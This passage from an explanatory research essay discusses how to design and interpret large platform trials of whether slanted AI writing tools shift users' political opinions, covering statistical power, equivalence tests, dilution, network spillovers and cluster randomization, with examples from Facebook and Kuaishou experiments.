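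People who use a chatbot for some of their answers are more common. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third said they had used language models for some of their survey work, though fewer than 10% did so very frequently. Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants in one pilot study copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some of the answers were obviously a chatbot's, though copying alone doesn't prove AI use. In the main study, they blocked pasting and added checks for bots, and only 4.7% tried to copy or paste. A few participants who passed the checks still gave identical nonsensical answers.

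Text analysis alone is unlikely to catch every case of AI use. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors easily detected simple AI use but performed close to chance against agents that imitated a whole person. However, those agents still left traces in their behaviour. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends measures including recording keystrokes and asking directly about AI use.

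Random assignment limits the error that arises when chatbots answer the survey for participants. If chatbots answer for 5% of people in both groups and the treatment does not affect those answers, a true effect of 0.04 SD shrinks only to about 0.038. A larger problem arises if having an AI writing tool makes people more comfortable with AI and they use it more often for the survey as well. Suppose chatbots answer for 10% of the treatment group and 5% of the control group, and the chatbots' answers are 10 points more favourable to AI in schools than the participants' own would have been. This creates a false effect of 0.5 points, or 0.02 SD, which may be as large as the real effect.

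### Issues on which the tool has no slant

Asking about many issues increases the risk of a false positive if researchers test each one separately and report only those where opinion moved. The risk falls if they first measure the tool's slant on each issue and then predict which answers should move and in which direction. They can reverse some scales so that a higher score always means agreement with the tool, then average the answers into one index. Gauthier and colleagues built their index of political attitudes to reduce the same risk.

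The survey should also include issues on which the tool has no measurable slant. Suppose the tool pushes posts towards gun control but leaves posts about public transport unchanged, and the treatment group is 1.5 points more favourable to gun control than the control group. If the treatment group is also 1.2 points more favourable to spending on public transport, something other than a writer effect probably contributed to both differences, such as conservatives dropping out of the treatment group. Subtracting one difference from the other leaves only 0.3 points that the slant might explain.

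The comparison works best when similar kinds of people support both positions, because dropout or a general political drift should then affect both answers about equally. But the issues must not be too closely related. If the tool persuades someone to support gun control, they may also change their mind about policing, and subtracting that change would hide part of the real effect.

With enough issues, researchers can test the more demanding prediction that opinions move furthest on the issues where the slant is strongest. A general tendency to agree with survey questions would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Röttger and colleagues wrote 100 balanced political propositions, so a large pool is practical, and each participant needs to answer only a few drawn at random.

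Chatbot-written answers could produce a false effect if the chatbots lean the same way as the tool on the same issues. Comparison issues would then make that effect look more convincing. Rilla and colleagues suggest live sessions in which participants answer aloud. These would be too expensive for a whole platform trial, but researchers could interview a few hundred randomly chosen people from each group and check whether their spoken answers matched their online ones.

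## What a null result rules out

A trial with a sound measure of opinion can still miss a real effect if it has too few participants. A null result rules out only effects outside its confidence interval, and researchers can estimate the interval's width before they recruit anyone.

### The smallest effect a study can detect

The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. Suppose a platform randomly assigns *n* users to each of two groups and measures opinion in standard deviations. Each group's average then has a sampling variance of 1/*n*, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2/*n*. The square root of this, √(2/*n*), is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true effect.

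By the usual 5% standard, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all estimates would fall short by chance. For an 80% chance of a significant estimate, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 standard errors in total.

A baseline survey leaves only 1 − *R*² of the variance, where *R*² is the share that participants' earlier answers explain. The formula is therefore:

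minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) × √(1 − *R*²)

Solving for *n* gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n* = 15.7 × (1 − *R*²) ÷ (effect)²

Detecting an effect of 0.03 SD takes about 17,400 people per group without a baseline survey, or about 8,700 with one whose answers explain half of the variance in the outcome. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

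A baseline survey improves precision more when people's earlier answers predict their later ones well. In the political ads experiment, Allcott and colleagues could rule out effects above 0.043 SD on knowledge, polarization, participation and confidence in the election. They could rule out effects above 0.024 SD on views of Donald Trump, probably because few people changed their minds about him during the campaign, so their earlier answers were very good predictors. Opinions on AI in schools are likely to be less settled. If earlier answers explained only a quarter of the variance, detecting 0.03 SD would take about 13,100 people per group. A writing tool's effects may therefore be hardest to measure precisely on the opinions it could most easily change.

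The formula gives a minimum because it assumes one main outcome and equal weight for every participant. If a study has eight main outcomes and corrects for this by dividing the 5% threshold by eight, the multiplier rises from 2.8 to about 3.6, and the study needs over 60% more people.

In *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (2023), Dean Eckles, a social scientist who used to work at Facebook, reports the predictions he wrote down before the first Meta results came out. He expected effects of 0.02 SD or less on every survey outcome. The standard errors turned out to be 0.01 SD or more, which he describes as "severe power problems". With a standard error of 0.01 SD, a study has only about a 50% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.02 SD, so a null result would be no surprise even if Eckles was right about the size of the effects.

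### Testing whether an effect is too small to matter

Failing to find an effect does not show that the effect is negligible. To show that, researchers can use an *equivalence test*. They choose the smallest effect they would care about in each direction, then check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those two limits. If it does, the data rule out effects that large. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% significance level.

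The experiment that removed reshared posts is an example. Eckles gives an unweighted 95% interval of −0.005 to 0.030 SD for the effect on affective polarization among its participants. The 90% interval is about −0.002 to 0.027 SD, so the researchers could have concluded that any effect was negligible if they had set their limits at 0.03 SD, but not at 0.02 SD. Both intervals rule out the fall of 0.02 SD that Eckles had predicted, but allow a rise of the same size.

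An equivalence test needs slightly more people than a test for an effect. If the tool has no effect, a study needs about 19,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out effects of 0.03 SD, assuming no baseline survey. Researchers should preregister the equivalence limits. Otherwise, they could see the results first and then choose limits just wide enough to contain the confidence interval.

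A limit is easier to choose when it is expressed as a share of people. Suppose opinion on an issue follows a bell curve, the public is evenly split, and a tool moves everyone by 0.03 SD. About 1.2% of people would cross the midpoint, turning a 50–50 split into roughly 51–49. If the split started at 80–20, fewer people would be close to the midpoint and only about 0.8% would cross. To rule out a shift of one person in a hundred on an evenly divided issue, a regulator would need a limit of 0.025 SD. Someone who crosses the midpoint of a survey scale would not necessarily change their vote.

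The right limit also depends on who will use the result. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978. Their own limit of 0.043 SD equals about two years of that growth. That would be a remarkable effect for six weeks of advertising, so a political scientist might be satisfied with ruling it out.

Allcott and colleagues' intervals rule out a gain of more than 30 net votes for every $1,000 spent on presidential Facebook ads. An earlier study of television ads, which they use for comparison, found a gain of about six. The null result is therefore compatible with Facebook ads being useless and with their being five times as cost-effective as television ads. The researchers acknowledge that very small effects could have justified the cost.

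Equivalence tests give a yes-or-no answer, but a null result also changes how plausible each possible effect is. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger objects to the deactivation paper's claim that its results can "constrain the discussion" of social media and democracy. He asks what people were saying before that they can no longer say, and complains that researchers put great care into producing estimates and almost none into working out how readers should update their beliefs.

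Suppose a study estimates an effect of exactly zero with a standard error of 0.01 SD. That estimate is about 270,000 times as likely if the true effect is zero as it would be if the true effect were 0.05 SD. It is about seven times as likely as it would be if the true effect were 0.02 SD, and less than twice as likely as it would be if the true effect were 0.01 SD. The result is therefore very strong evidence against the view that a three-month change in the feed shifts attitudes by 0.05 SD, but very little evidence against a shift of 0.01 SD.

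These calculations cover only chance variation between participants. A larger sample would have narrowed the intervals, but it would not have accounted for later changes in the product or the political situation. Neil Malhotra, who worked on the Meta studies, notes in Stanford Graduate School of Business's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that the results apply only to the algorithms of autumn 2020. Munger points out that Instagram's feed had already changed substantially by the time the first papers appeared.

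### How dilution hides an effect on writers

A writing tool presents a harder problem than a feed because most users will not write about the issue under study. Suppose the tool shifts the views of people who write about an issue by 0.45 SD, and 2% of users do so during the trial. The average effect across everyone offered the tool is

0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009 SD

Detecting this would take about 194,000 people per group without a baseline survey, or about 97,000 if earlier answers explained half of the variance.

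This calculation rests on four assumptions. An effect of 0.45 SD is towards the upper end of the rough range for the standardized testing experiment, and about twice what Jakesch and colleagues found for social media. The 2% is a guess, since no platform has published the share of its users who write about a given political issue with an AI tool. The calculation also assumes that the effect lasts until the survey and that the tool does not influence the other 98% of users, for example through the posts they read. The required sample varies enormously with the first two numbers:

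| Effect on people who write about the issue | Share of users who do so | Average effect | People per group, no baseline | People per group, *R*² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 SD | 10% | 0.045 SD | 7,700 | 3,900 |
| 0.20 SD | 10% | 0.020 SD | 39,200 | 19,600 |
| 0.45 SD | 2% | 0.009 SD | 194,000 | 97,000 |
| 0.20 SD | 2% | 0.004 SD | 980,000 | 490,000 |

Even Meta would struggle to recruit the larger samples. In 2020, only 75,276 of the 14.6 million Facebook users it invited completed the baseline survey, according to Allcott and colleagues. At that rate, recruiting two groups of 194,000 would take about 75 million invitations, and more if some participants later dropped out.

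Dilution also limits what a null result can show about writers. Suppose a trial ruled out average effects above 0.03 SD, about as precisely as the Meta studies did, and 2% of users wrote about the issue. The effect on those writers could still be as large as 0.03 ÷ 0.02 = 1.5 SD, more than three times the largest effect in the laboratory. Researchers could therefore accurately report "no effect on 35,000 users" while having almost no evidence about whether the tool changes the minds of people who use it to write about politics.

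The most efficient remedy is to recruit people who are likely to write about the issue. If a platform could use past activity to find a sample in which 20% would write about it, the average effect would be 0.09 SD, and 1,900 people per trial arm would be enough. Researchers would have to select participants before the trial began, because a tool that makes writing easier could also change who writes. The results would apply to frequent political writers, and the effect on the whole population would still be small unless those writers influenced others.

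### Small estimates and large aggregate effects

Small effects in an experiment can also be consistent with a large effect on society. Tom Cunningham, in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* (2023), makes this argument about the first Meta experiments. Cunningham, an economist who previously worked at Facebook and Twitter, calculates that changing the feed had an effect on affective polarization of less than 0.03 SD. Over the previous 40 years, affective polarization in the United States had grown by about 1.1 SD. (The yearly figure that Allcott and colleagues cite would imply a little less, about 0.8 SD.)

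Cunningham lists six ways in which the total effect of social media could differ from the experimental estimates: depth, breadth, duration, timing, category and population. On depth, the experiments reduced users' exposure to political content on Facebook by only about 15%. On breadth, they changed participants' feeds but not those of their friends and families. He puts the duration at a month and a half, roughly the time from the start of the experiments to election day, although the altered feeds continued until late December. On timing, Facebook had already sharply reduced the amount of partisan content in circulation. Category and population presumably mean that the experiments covered only one kind of social media and only the people who took part.

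After roughly allowing for all six, Cunningham estimates that the aggregate effect is 10 or 20 times as large as the effects these experiments would measure. If effects were proportional to both the share of political content removed and the duration, the multiplier would be more than 500, because removing all political content is nearly seven times as large a change as removing 15%, and ten years is 80 times as long as a month and a half. A multiplier of 10 or 20 therefore makes sense only if effects level off or fade.

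Cunningham's multiplier turns an effect of 0.03 SD into 0.3 to 0.6 SD, or roughly a quarter to a half of the growth in polarization over 40 years. He also says the results are consistent with social media being entirely responsible for that growth, but this is consistent with his numbers only for the period since social media became widespread. If polarization grew at a steady pace, it grew by about 0.4 SD in the last 15 years, which is within his range.

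However, 0.03 SD is the largest effect the experiments cannot rule out, not the best estimate. If the true effect is zero, multiplying it by 20 still gives zero. Cunningham's argument shows that the experiments cannot settle the question, but it is not evidence that social media has a large effect.

The deactivation experiment, published the following year, partly tests the argument about depth. If a 15% reduction in exposure changed polarization by 0.03 SD, and effects were proportional to the reduction, leaving Facebook altogether should change it by about 0.2 SD. Allcott and colleagues would have detected a change of that size, since they detected an effect half as large on knowledge of recent news, but their estimates for polarization were close to zero. Either the effect of the smaller changes was well below 0.03 SD or it does not grow in proportion to exposure. The experiment does not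 test the arguments about breadth and duration, because it was short and changed only individuals' use.

In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) object, on grounds of duration, to claims that the Meta experiments "rule out" moderate effects on society. They compare studies that take social media away with a hypothetical experiment on the language-learning app Duolingo. If long-time users stopped for a week, they would stay about as fluent as before, but nobody would conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Short studies can even get the direction of an effect wrong. A trial of quitting cigarettes that ended after two weeks would make smoking look beneficial, because smokers tend to become irritable and gain weight when they first quit.

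Bak-Coleman and colleagues think such problems probably make experimental estimates too small, but they acknowledge that feedback can also dampen or reverse an effect as it spreads through society. For example, opponents of a policy might campaign harder when they see more posts supporting it. The multiplier could then be less than one, and researchers would have no reason to assume that a small individual effect conceals a large collective one.

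Cunningham himself doubts that social media explains most of the growth in American polarization. Polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the increase since 2014 was among people without internet access. Partisan argument also spreads through cable television and talk radio, and other countries with social media have not had a similar increase. Messing also thinks any effect is likely to be small, and notes that affective polarization has fallen in Britain, Japan and Germany. These comparisons cover whole societies over decades, as the question does, and they make it unlikely that social media is the main cause, though they are weaker evidence against a modest contribution. They are also not experiments, and a country's party system could hide or magnify an effect.

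A trial of a writing tool could give people the complete tool instead of changing 15% of what they see, so it would need little adjustment for depth. It could also begin before people had used the tool for years, which would avoid the Duolingo problem. Researchers would still have to adjust for breadth and duration. Cunningham compared social media with decades of opinion data, but embedded AI writing tools are too new for that, so researchers would have less outside evidence for checking whether a large multiplier was plausible.

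A slanted tool could also move average opinion without affecting polarization. Messing describes his earlier field experiment, in which Facebook made political news more prominent in people's feeds. Participants' positions on issues, especially those of moderates, shifted to the left, the side that most of the news favoured. This shift is closer to what a slanted writing tool might do than any change in feelings about the parties, and Cunningham's doubts about polarization would not rule it out.

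### Why significant results from small studies tend to be too large

Small studies often miss real effects, but when they find one, they tend to overestimate it. A small sample produces estimates that vary widely around the true effect, and only the larger estimates reach statistical significance. If journals and readers pay attention mainly to significant results, the published estimates will be too large on average, even if every researcher is honest and careful.

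In the X experiment, for example, Gauthier and colleagues estimated that switching the algorithm on had an effect of 0.12 SD, based on a comparison of only about 1,200 people. The 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.21 implies a standard error of about 0.043 SD, so an estimate had to be at least 0.085 SD to be significant. If the true effect had been smaller than that, an accurate estimate of it would have been a null result.

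If the true effect were 0.05 SD, which is inside the interval, an experiment of this size would have about a one-in-five chance of producing a significant result. The significant estimates would average about 0.11 SD, more than twice the true effect and very close to what Gauthier and colleagues reported. If the true effect were 0.12 SD, about four in five such experiments would produce a significant result, and the significant estimates would average about 0.14 SD, only slightly too high. If the true effect were 0.01 SD, about a quarter of the significant results would be in the wrong direction.

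None of this shows that the X estimate is too large. Its P-value of 0.004 is well below the usual threshold, and answers to several separate questions moved in the same direction. The researchers also preregistered the experiment and reported the null result for switching the algorithm off, so they did not publish only the estimates that showed an effect. Still, the lower half of the interval deserves more weight than the headline figure suggests, particularly since the estimates from most larger feed experiments were below 0.05 SD.

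The choice of where to run an experiment can exaggerate effects too. Gelman (2015), in *The connection between varying treatment effects and the well-known optimism*, prints a letter from Jacob Hartog about a study in which Hunt Allcott and Sendhil Mullainathan found that sites that agree to randomized trials differ from other sites in ways related to the size of the effect. Hartog concludes that an especially large estimate may reflect the sample as much as the world. With writing tools, the bias could go the other way, since a company that suspects its tool is slanted has less reason to agree to a trial.

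Exaggerated estimates can also lead researchers to recruit too few people for the next study. A team repeating the X experiment might assume that the estimate of 0.12 SD is correct and again recruit about 600 people per group. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, the team would need about 3,500 per group. For a writing tool, the same mistake would make the dilution problem worse. If the laboratory effect of 0.45 SD is twice the true one, and 2% of users write about the issue, a trial without a baseline survey would need about 774,000 people per group instead of 194,000. Researchers should therefore plan for an effect well below the published estimate.

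## Spillovers between users and designs that capture them

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that a person's answers depend only on their own assignment, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. This is usually reasonable for a blood pressure pill, but it may fail on a social platform, where people in the control group can read posts that treated users wrote with the tool. If those posts change the readers' views, one person's treatment has affected someone else's outcome. This effect is called a spillover.

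The *direct effect* is how much a person changes when they get the tool and their contacts' access stays the same. The *spillover effect* is how much they change when their contacts get the tool and their own access stays the same. The *rollout effect*, which matters most for public opinion, is how much people change on average if everyone has the tool rather than nobody. Viviano, Lei and colleagues (2023) call this the global average treatment effect in *Causal clustering*.

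Suppose a tool moves its user by 0.02 SD, and reading posts by contacts who all have the tool moves a person by another 0.03 SD. The rollout effect is then 0.05 SD. If a platform gives the tool to a random half of its users, about half of the contacts of people in each group will have it, so reading moves both groups by about 0.015 SD. The difference between the groups is still 0.02 SD, which is less than half of the rollout effect. If slanted posts instead provoked readers into disagreeing, the spillover would be negative and the same comparison would overestimate the rollout effect.

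### How a voting message reached people's friends

The best-known evidence of political spillovers online comes from the US congressional elections of 2 November 2010. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned American adults who used Facebook that day to three groups. About 60 million saw a message encouraging them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. About 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

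The message with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points compared with no message. The message without pictures had no detectable effect.

To look for spillovers, the researchers compared friends of people who had received the message with friends of people who had not. They assigned the message at random, so shared interests between friends could not explain a difference. Each close friend who received the message made a person 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Close friendships were the top fifth by how often the two people interacted, and the average user had about ten. Messages to other Facebook friends had no detectable effect on a person's voting.

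Ordinary significance tests treat people as independent, but friends are not independent of each other. Bond and colleagues therefore kept the network and the votes as they were, reshuffled who had received the message, and recalculated the effect many times. In 95% of the reshuffles, the recalculated effect was between −0.181 and 0.174 points. The estimate from the actual data is only just outside this range, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

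The researchers estimated that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 through close friends. They got the second figure by multiplying the effect of one treated friend by the number of close friends, which assumes that each treated friend adds the same effect. The data can barely test this assumption. Since 98% of users received the message with pictures, about four in five people with ten close friends had all ten treated, and hardly anyone had fewer than eight. The data for these people therefore mostly compare ten treated friends with nine, and don't show the effect of going from zero to one.

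Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election, with three of the original researchers on the team. The direct effect was 0.24 percentage points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.44), and each treated close friend added about 0.10 points. They estimated that the intervention produced 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through friends. The spillovers were about twice as large as the direct effect, compared with more than four times as large in the original experiment.

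Comparing only treated and untreated users would have missed most of these votes. But voting is a visible act on a fixed day, and friends can easily remind each other to do it. A small change in someone's opinion about fracking is harder to notice and copy, so a writing tool's spillovers could be much smaller relative to its direct effect.

### Opinions that pass through edited posts

For writing tools, the closest thing to evidence on network effects is the model that Tsirtsis and colleagues built on their audit of slanted rewrites. In that model, people repeatedly average their original opinion, which keeps a weight of λ (their stubbornness), with what their contacts' posts appear to say. In the simplest version, the tool turns a writer's opinion *x* into a post that reads as

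*m* · *x* + (1 − *m*) · ν

Here ν (nu) is the fixed opinion that the tool pulls every post towards, and *m* is the weight on the writer's own opinion. If *m* is 1, the tool changes nothing. If *m* is 0.9, it moves each post a tenth of the way towards ν.

Now suppose that everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. The final shift in average opinion is then the tool's initial push multiplied by

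(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

With λ = 0.3 and *m* = 0.9, this is 0.7 ÷ 0.37, or about 1.9.

The amplification builds up over several rounds. If opinions average 0.5 and ν is 0.8, the first edited posts average 0.53. Readers give them a weight of 0.7 and move by 0.021. In each later round, people write from their new opinions and the tool edits those posts too, which adds 63% (0.7 × 0.9) of the previous round's movement. The total approaches 0.057, with about 90% of the shift happening within five rounds. But a round has no fixed length in the model. A two-month trial would capture nearly all of the shift if a round lasts a week, but would end before the first round did if a round lasts three months.

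Spillovers amplify the effect of a weaker tool more than that of a stronger one. At the same level of user stubbornness, the effect of a tool that moves posts 1% of the way towards ν is multiplied by 2.3, while the effect of one that moves them halfway is multiplied by only 1.1. The stronger tool still causes the larger total shift, but an audit of single posts would underestimate the weaker tool's effect by a larger factor.

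Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users. A random 60% of users passed every post through the tool, whose edits were modelled on those of Gemma 3. On abortion, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the average initial push, the highest figure from many combinations of settings. Under the simple formula, amplification of that size would require a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less, meaning that people give their own starting opinion about a tenth of the weight or less.

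Earlier researchers have tested the underlying averaging model on people, but Tsirtsis and colleagues did not test the version with an AI tool. They call for a large user study on a platform. For their simulations, they chose values for stubbornness instead of measuring it. In the model, readers take edited posts at face value, and the amplification would be weaker if real readers discounted those posts.

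### Why comparing writers could find almost nothing

Because the model leaves out the writer effect, giving one person the tool barely changes that person's opinion. Contacts influenced by the post can influence the writer in return, but if the writer has 100 equally influential contacts, this effect would be about 0.0001 on the scale from 0 to 1.

If the platform gives this tool to a random half of its users, people with and without it read the same mixture of edited and unedited posts. With the values above, both groups drift from 0.5 to about 0.531, so the difference between them is roughly zero. A full rollout would move everyone to about 0.557. Recruiting more users wouldn't help, because it would only make the near-zero estimate more precise. The researchers might notice that both groups had drifted, but they couldn't tell whether the tool or the news was responsible.

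Writers changed their views in the laboratory experiments, so a real trial would probably find a direct effect greater than zero. It would still miss the tool's effect on readers, which could be larger.

### Assigning connected groups

The usual remedy is cluster randomization, which divides the network into groups with many links inside them and few between them, then randomly assigns whole groups to get the tool or not. Users then mostly read posts by people with the same treatment status. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes Facebook's system for running such experiments and two case studies with significant network effects.

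The method of assignment can greatly change the estimated effect. In *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, Min, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same changes twice on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The changes, to video ranking and to the sharing panel, encouraged people to share more videos. Shares rose by 7.8% when the researchers assigned individual users, and by 26.6% when they assigned clusters of users in a parallel experiment. They attribute the difference to people who receive a video and share something in return, because these responses mostly stay within the treatment group only when friends are assigned to it together.

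Clustering makes estimates less precise, however. People in the same cluster tend to have similar opinions and hear about the same events, so a second respondent from a cluster adds less information than the first. To match the precision of individual assignment, the sample must be larger by a factor of

1 + (*k* − 1)ρ

Here *k* is the number of people surveyed in each cluster and ρ (rho) is the intracluster correlation, the share of the variation in opinion that lies between clusters. If ρ is 0.05, researchers who survey 50 people per cluster need 3.45 times as many people as they would without clustering. Surveying ten per cluster reduces this to 1.45 times, so it is better to survey a few people in many clusters. At the same ρ, with 200 clusters in each group, even a survey of millions would be no more precise than one of 4,000 unconnected people per group.

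Adjusting for earlier data recovers some of the lost precision. Min and colleagues used this adjustment to reduce the variance by 94% when estimating how many users stayed active on Kuaishou. It would probably help less with opinions, because a survey would have only a few people's answers from each cluster, whereas past activity averaged over large groups of users predicts future activity very well.

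Engineers also have to decide how similar in size to make the clusters. Min and colleagues capped them at 250,000 users so that no huge cluster could unbalance the experiment. Karrer and colleagues found that, with their statistical adjustment, clusters of unequal size captured spillovers better and were no less accurate. A likely reason is that communities vary in size, and splitting them to equalize the clusters separates people who influence each other.

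### When clusters leak

Real networks do not divide into isolated clusters. Min and colleagues sorted about 370 million Kuaishou users into 73,340 clusters averaging about 5,000 people, yet only 44.7% of shares stayed within a cluster. They also report that 90% of the shares in their cluster experiment stayed within the same group, but that figure excludes shares sent to people outside the experiment, who were the great majority of users. People with the new features therefore still had a lot of contact with people who lacked them, so the 26.6% increase in sharing probably underestimates the effect of a full rollout. If the effect grew linearly with the proportion of contacts who had the features, a full rollout would raise sharing by roughly 50%.

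Viviano and colleagues worked out that leakage can bias the estimate by at most the size of the spillover multiplied by the average share of a person's contacts who are outside their cluster. The tool from the start of this section has a direct effect of 0.02 SD and a spillover of 0.03 SD. If 55% of contacts are outside the cluster and half of the clusters get the tool, an average of 72.5% of a treated user's contacts will have it, compared with 27.5% of a control user's. The trial would measure 0.02 + 0.45 × 0.03 = 0.0335 SD instead of the full effect of 0.05 SD.

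This calculation covers only influence from direct contacts. In the model by Tsirtsis and colleagues, opinions pass from person to person, so some of the effect leaves the cluster at every step. The table shows results from the model with λ = 0.3 and *m* = 0.9, assuming that influence from outside a cluster comes evenly from all users, half of whom have the tool.

| Share of influence that comes from within the cluster | Effect the trial would find | Share of the rollout effect |
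|---|---|---|
| 0% (same as assigning individuals) | 0 | 0% |
| 45% | 0.012 | 21% |
| 90% | 0.043 | 75% |
| 100% | 0.057 | 100% |

With Kuaishou's level of leakage, a cluster trial would miss about four fifths of the effect, so a null result would be weak evidence about the effects of a rollout.

Larger clusters contain spillovers better, but there are fewer of them to randomize. Viviano and colleagues illustrate this with a farm insurance experiment in rural China. About half of people's connections were with someone outside their own village, so randomizing by village would have contained spillovers poorly. About 99% were within the same region, but there were only 48 regions. Assigning a writing tool by country or language would involve a similar trade-off.

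Whether clustering is worthwhile therefore depends on the number of clusters and the size of the spillovers. Using data on all Facebook users, Viviano and colleagues calculate that clustering is better for a yes-or-no outcome if spillovers could reach about 0.3 percentage points. With only 500 equal clusters and half of each person's contacts outside their cluster, the threshold is 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 5% of the range. Both thresholds assume worst-case bias and variance, and that researchers measure everyone. A trial that surveyed only a few people in each cluster would lose less precision by clustering, so smaller spillovers could justify it.

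A platform's data also do not show every connection between users. Bond and colleagues thought that in-person conversations might explain part of the effect on close friends. Clusters drawn from Facebook activity would separate a couple who talk about politics at dinner but never interact online.

Researchers can also build many small clusters, each made up of one user and that user's contacts. *Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects with the Ego-Cluster Experimental Design* (2026) traces this method to LinkedIn. A later version increased the sample size fivefold, according to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026). The method would suit an opinion survey, because researchers would only need answers from the user at the centre of each cluster. But most of the contacts' own contacts would not have the tool, so the trial would capture little beyond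 the first step of influence. In the example above, the first step accounts for 0.021 of the eventual 0.057.

### Varying the share of users who have the tool

Ordinary cluster randomization measures the combined effect on writers and readers. A two-stage design can separate the two effects. Researchers first assign each cluster a share of users to treat, such as none, a quarter or three quarters, and then randomly choose which of its users get the tool. They estimate the direct effect by comparing users with and without the tool in the same cluster, and the spillover effect by comparing users without the tool in heavily treated clusters to users in untreated clusters.

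The model by Tsirtsis and colleagues predicts that in clusters with no leakage, average opinion would rise from 0.5 to 0.517 with a quarter of users treated and to 0.545 with three quarters, but treated and untreated people in the same cluster would hardly differ. If the tool influenced only its users, treated and untreated people would differ within each cluster, and untreated people would give the same answers in every cluster. Few other explanations would produce the pattern the model predicts, so this design tests the model better than a simple comparison of clusters does.

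Two-stage designs need more clusters because each treatment level must have enough of its own. Influence that leaks between clusters also makes the levels more alike. If 45% of influence comes from within the cluster, a planned difference of 75 percentage points in the share treated becomes a difference of about 34 points in what people experience. Researchers might then conclude that spillovers are weak when the clusters' exposure differed less than planned.

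### Randomizing what readers see

A platform can also assign writers and readers to treatments separately. Min and colleagues note that companies already run such experiments on sharing, with one treatment for senders and another for recipients.

The 2012 voting experiment used a version of this design. In 2010, people who saw the message at the top of the feed could also see stories about friends who had voted, so the researchers could not separate the two effects. In 2012, Jones and colleagues randomized the message and the stories independently. They estimated that the message raised turnout by 0.12 percentage points and the stories by 0.10, but both intervals included zero, even with 15 million people matched to voting records. This was partly because the groups were so uneven in size. Facebook wanted most users to have the same experience, so 96% of people got both treatments and each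 of the other three combinations got only 1% or 2%. More even groups would have given much more precise estimates from the same number of people.

The platform could give the writing tool to some users and, separately, hide posts written with it from a random set of readers, replacing them with other posts on the same topics. Comparing these readers with the rest would estimate how posts written with the tool affect readers, without requiring well-separated clusters.

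Hiding the posts would also remove the people who chose to use the tool, who may differ from other writers in their opinions as well as their wording. Readers could still hear the same arguments from friends who had seen the posts. Like the small clusters, this design mainly measures the first step of influence, so adding its result to the direct effect would not give the full effect of a rollout.

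### Correcting for spillovers afterwards

Researchers can also keep the same assignment and account for spillovers in the analysis. This requires an *exposure mapping*, a rule that reduces everyone's assignments to the few facts that matter for each person. Bond and colleagues in effect used the number of close friends who received the message. For a writing tool, the mapping might use whether a person has the tool and what share of the posts they read came from people who have it. Researchers then compare people with different exposures, giving more weight to those whose exposure was unlikely.

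This often fails in large networks because extreme exposures, such as having every contact use the tool, are so rare. If each user has an even chance of getting the tool, someone with 20 contacts has about one chance in a million that all 20 will have it. An estimate of the full rollout's effect would therefore depend on a handful of people with very large weights. Viviano and colleagues point out that the problem grows exponentially with the number of contacts and worsens when those contacts are in different clusters.

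The choice of mapping matters too. A close friend was defined as someone in the top fifth by interaction in 2010, a cut-off that Bond and colleagues describe as arbitrary, and in the top tenth in 2012. For a writing tool, a mapping based on direct contacts would miss influence from friends of friends. *A General Exposure-Mapping-Agnostic Framework for Causal Inference under Interference* (2026) offers estimators that do not require researchers to choose a mapping. But some of its simulated networks have so many links between clusters that they violate one of the method's own assumptions, so leakage remains a concern with this method.

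A simulation can run the same population with and without a writing tool, so researchers can check which trial design best estimates the tool's true effect. This check is impossible in a real trial. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) recreated Facebook's 2010 voting experiment with 20,000 simulated users, each controlled by a language model and placed in a network based on real Twitter data. As in the original experiment, messages showing friends' participation raised turnout more than plain ones and also influenced untreated users, but the sizes of the effects did not match. Researchers planning a trial could give a simulated tool a known effect and reject any design that failed to detect it, but they would still need real people to measure the size of the real tool's effect.

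## Choosing what to randomize in a writing tool

Researchers also have to decide what the treatment group gets. They could give the tool to only some users to measure the effect of having it, or give it to everyone and vary how it works to measure the effect of those differences.

| What differs between the groups | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the tool | What does having the tool change, for whatever reason? | Mixes slant with longer, better and more frequent writing |
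| A prompt encouraging people to use it | What does the tool do to people who use it because of the prompt? | Few people may respond to the prompt |
| The model behind the suggestions | Would switching models change opinion? | Models differ in much besides slant |
| The hidden instructions given to the model | What does a particular slant do? | A small change in wording can have side effects |
| The interface | Does it matter how the text reaches the user? | Also changes how many people use the tool |
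| A filter that preserves the user's position | Would reducing the slant reduce its effect? | May remove only part of the slant |

### Why access alone does not isolate slant

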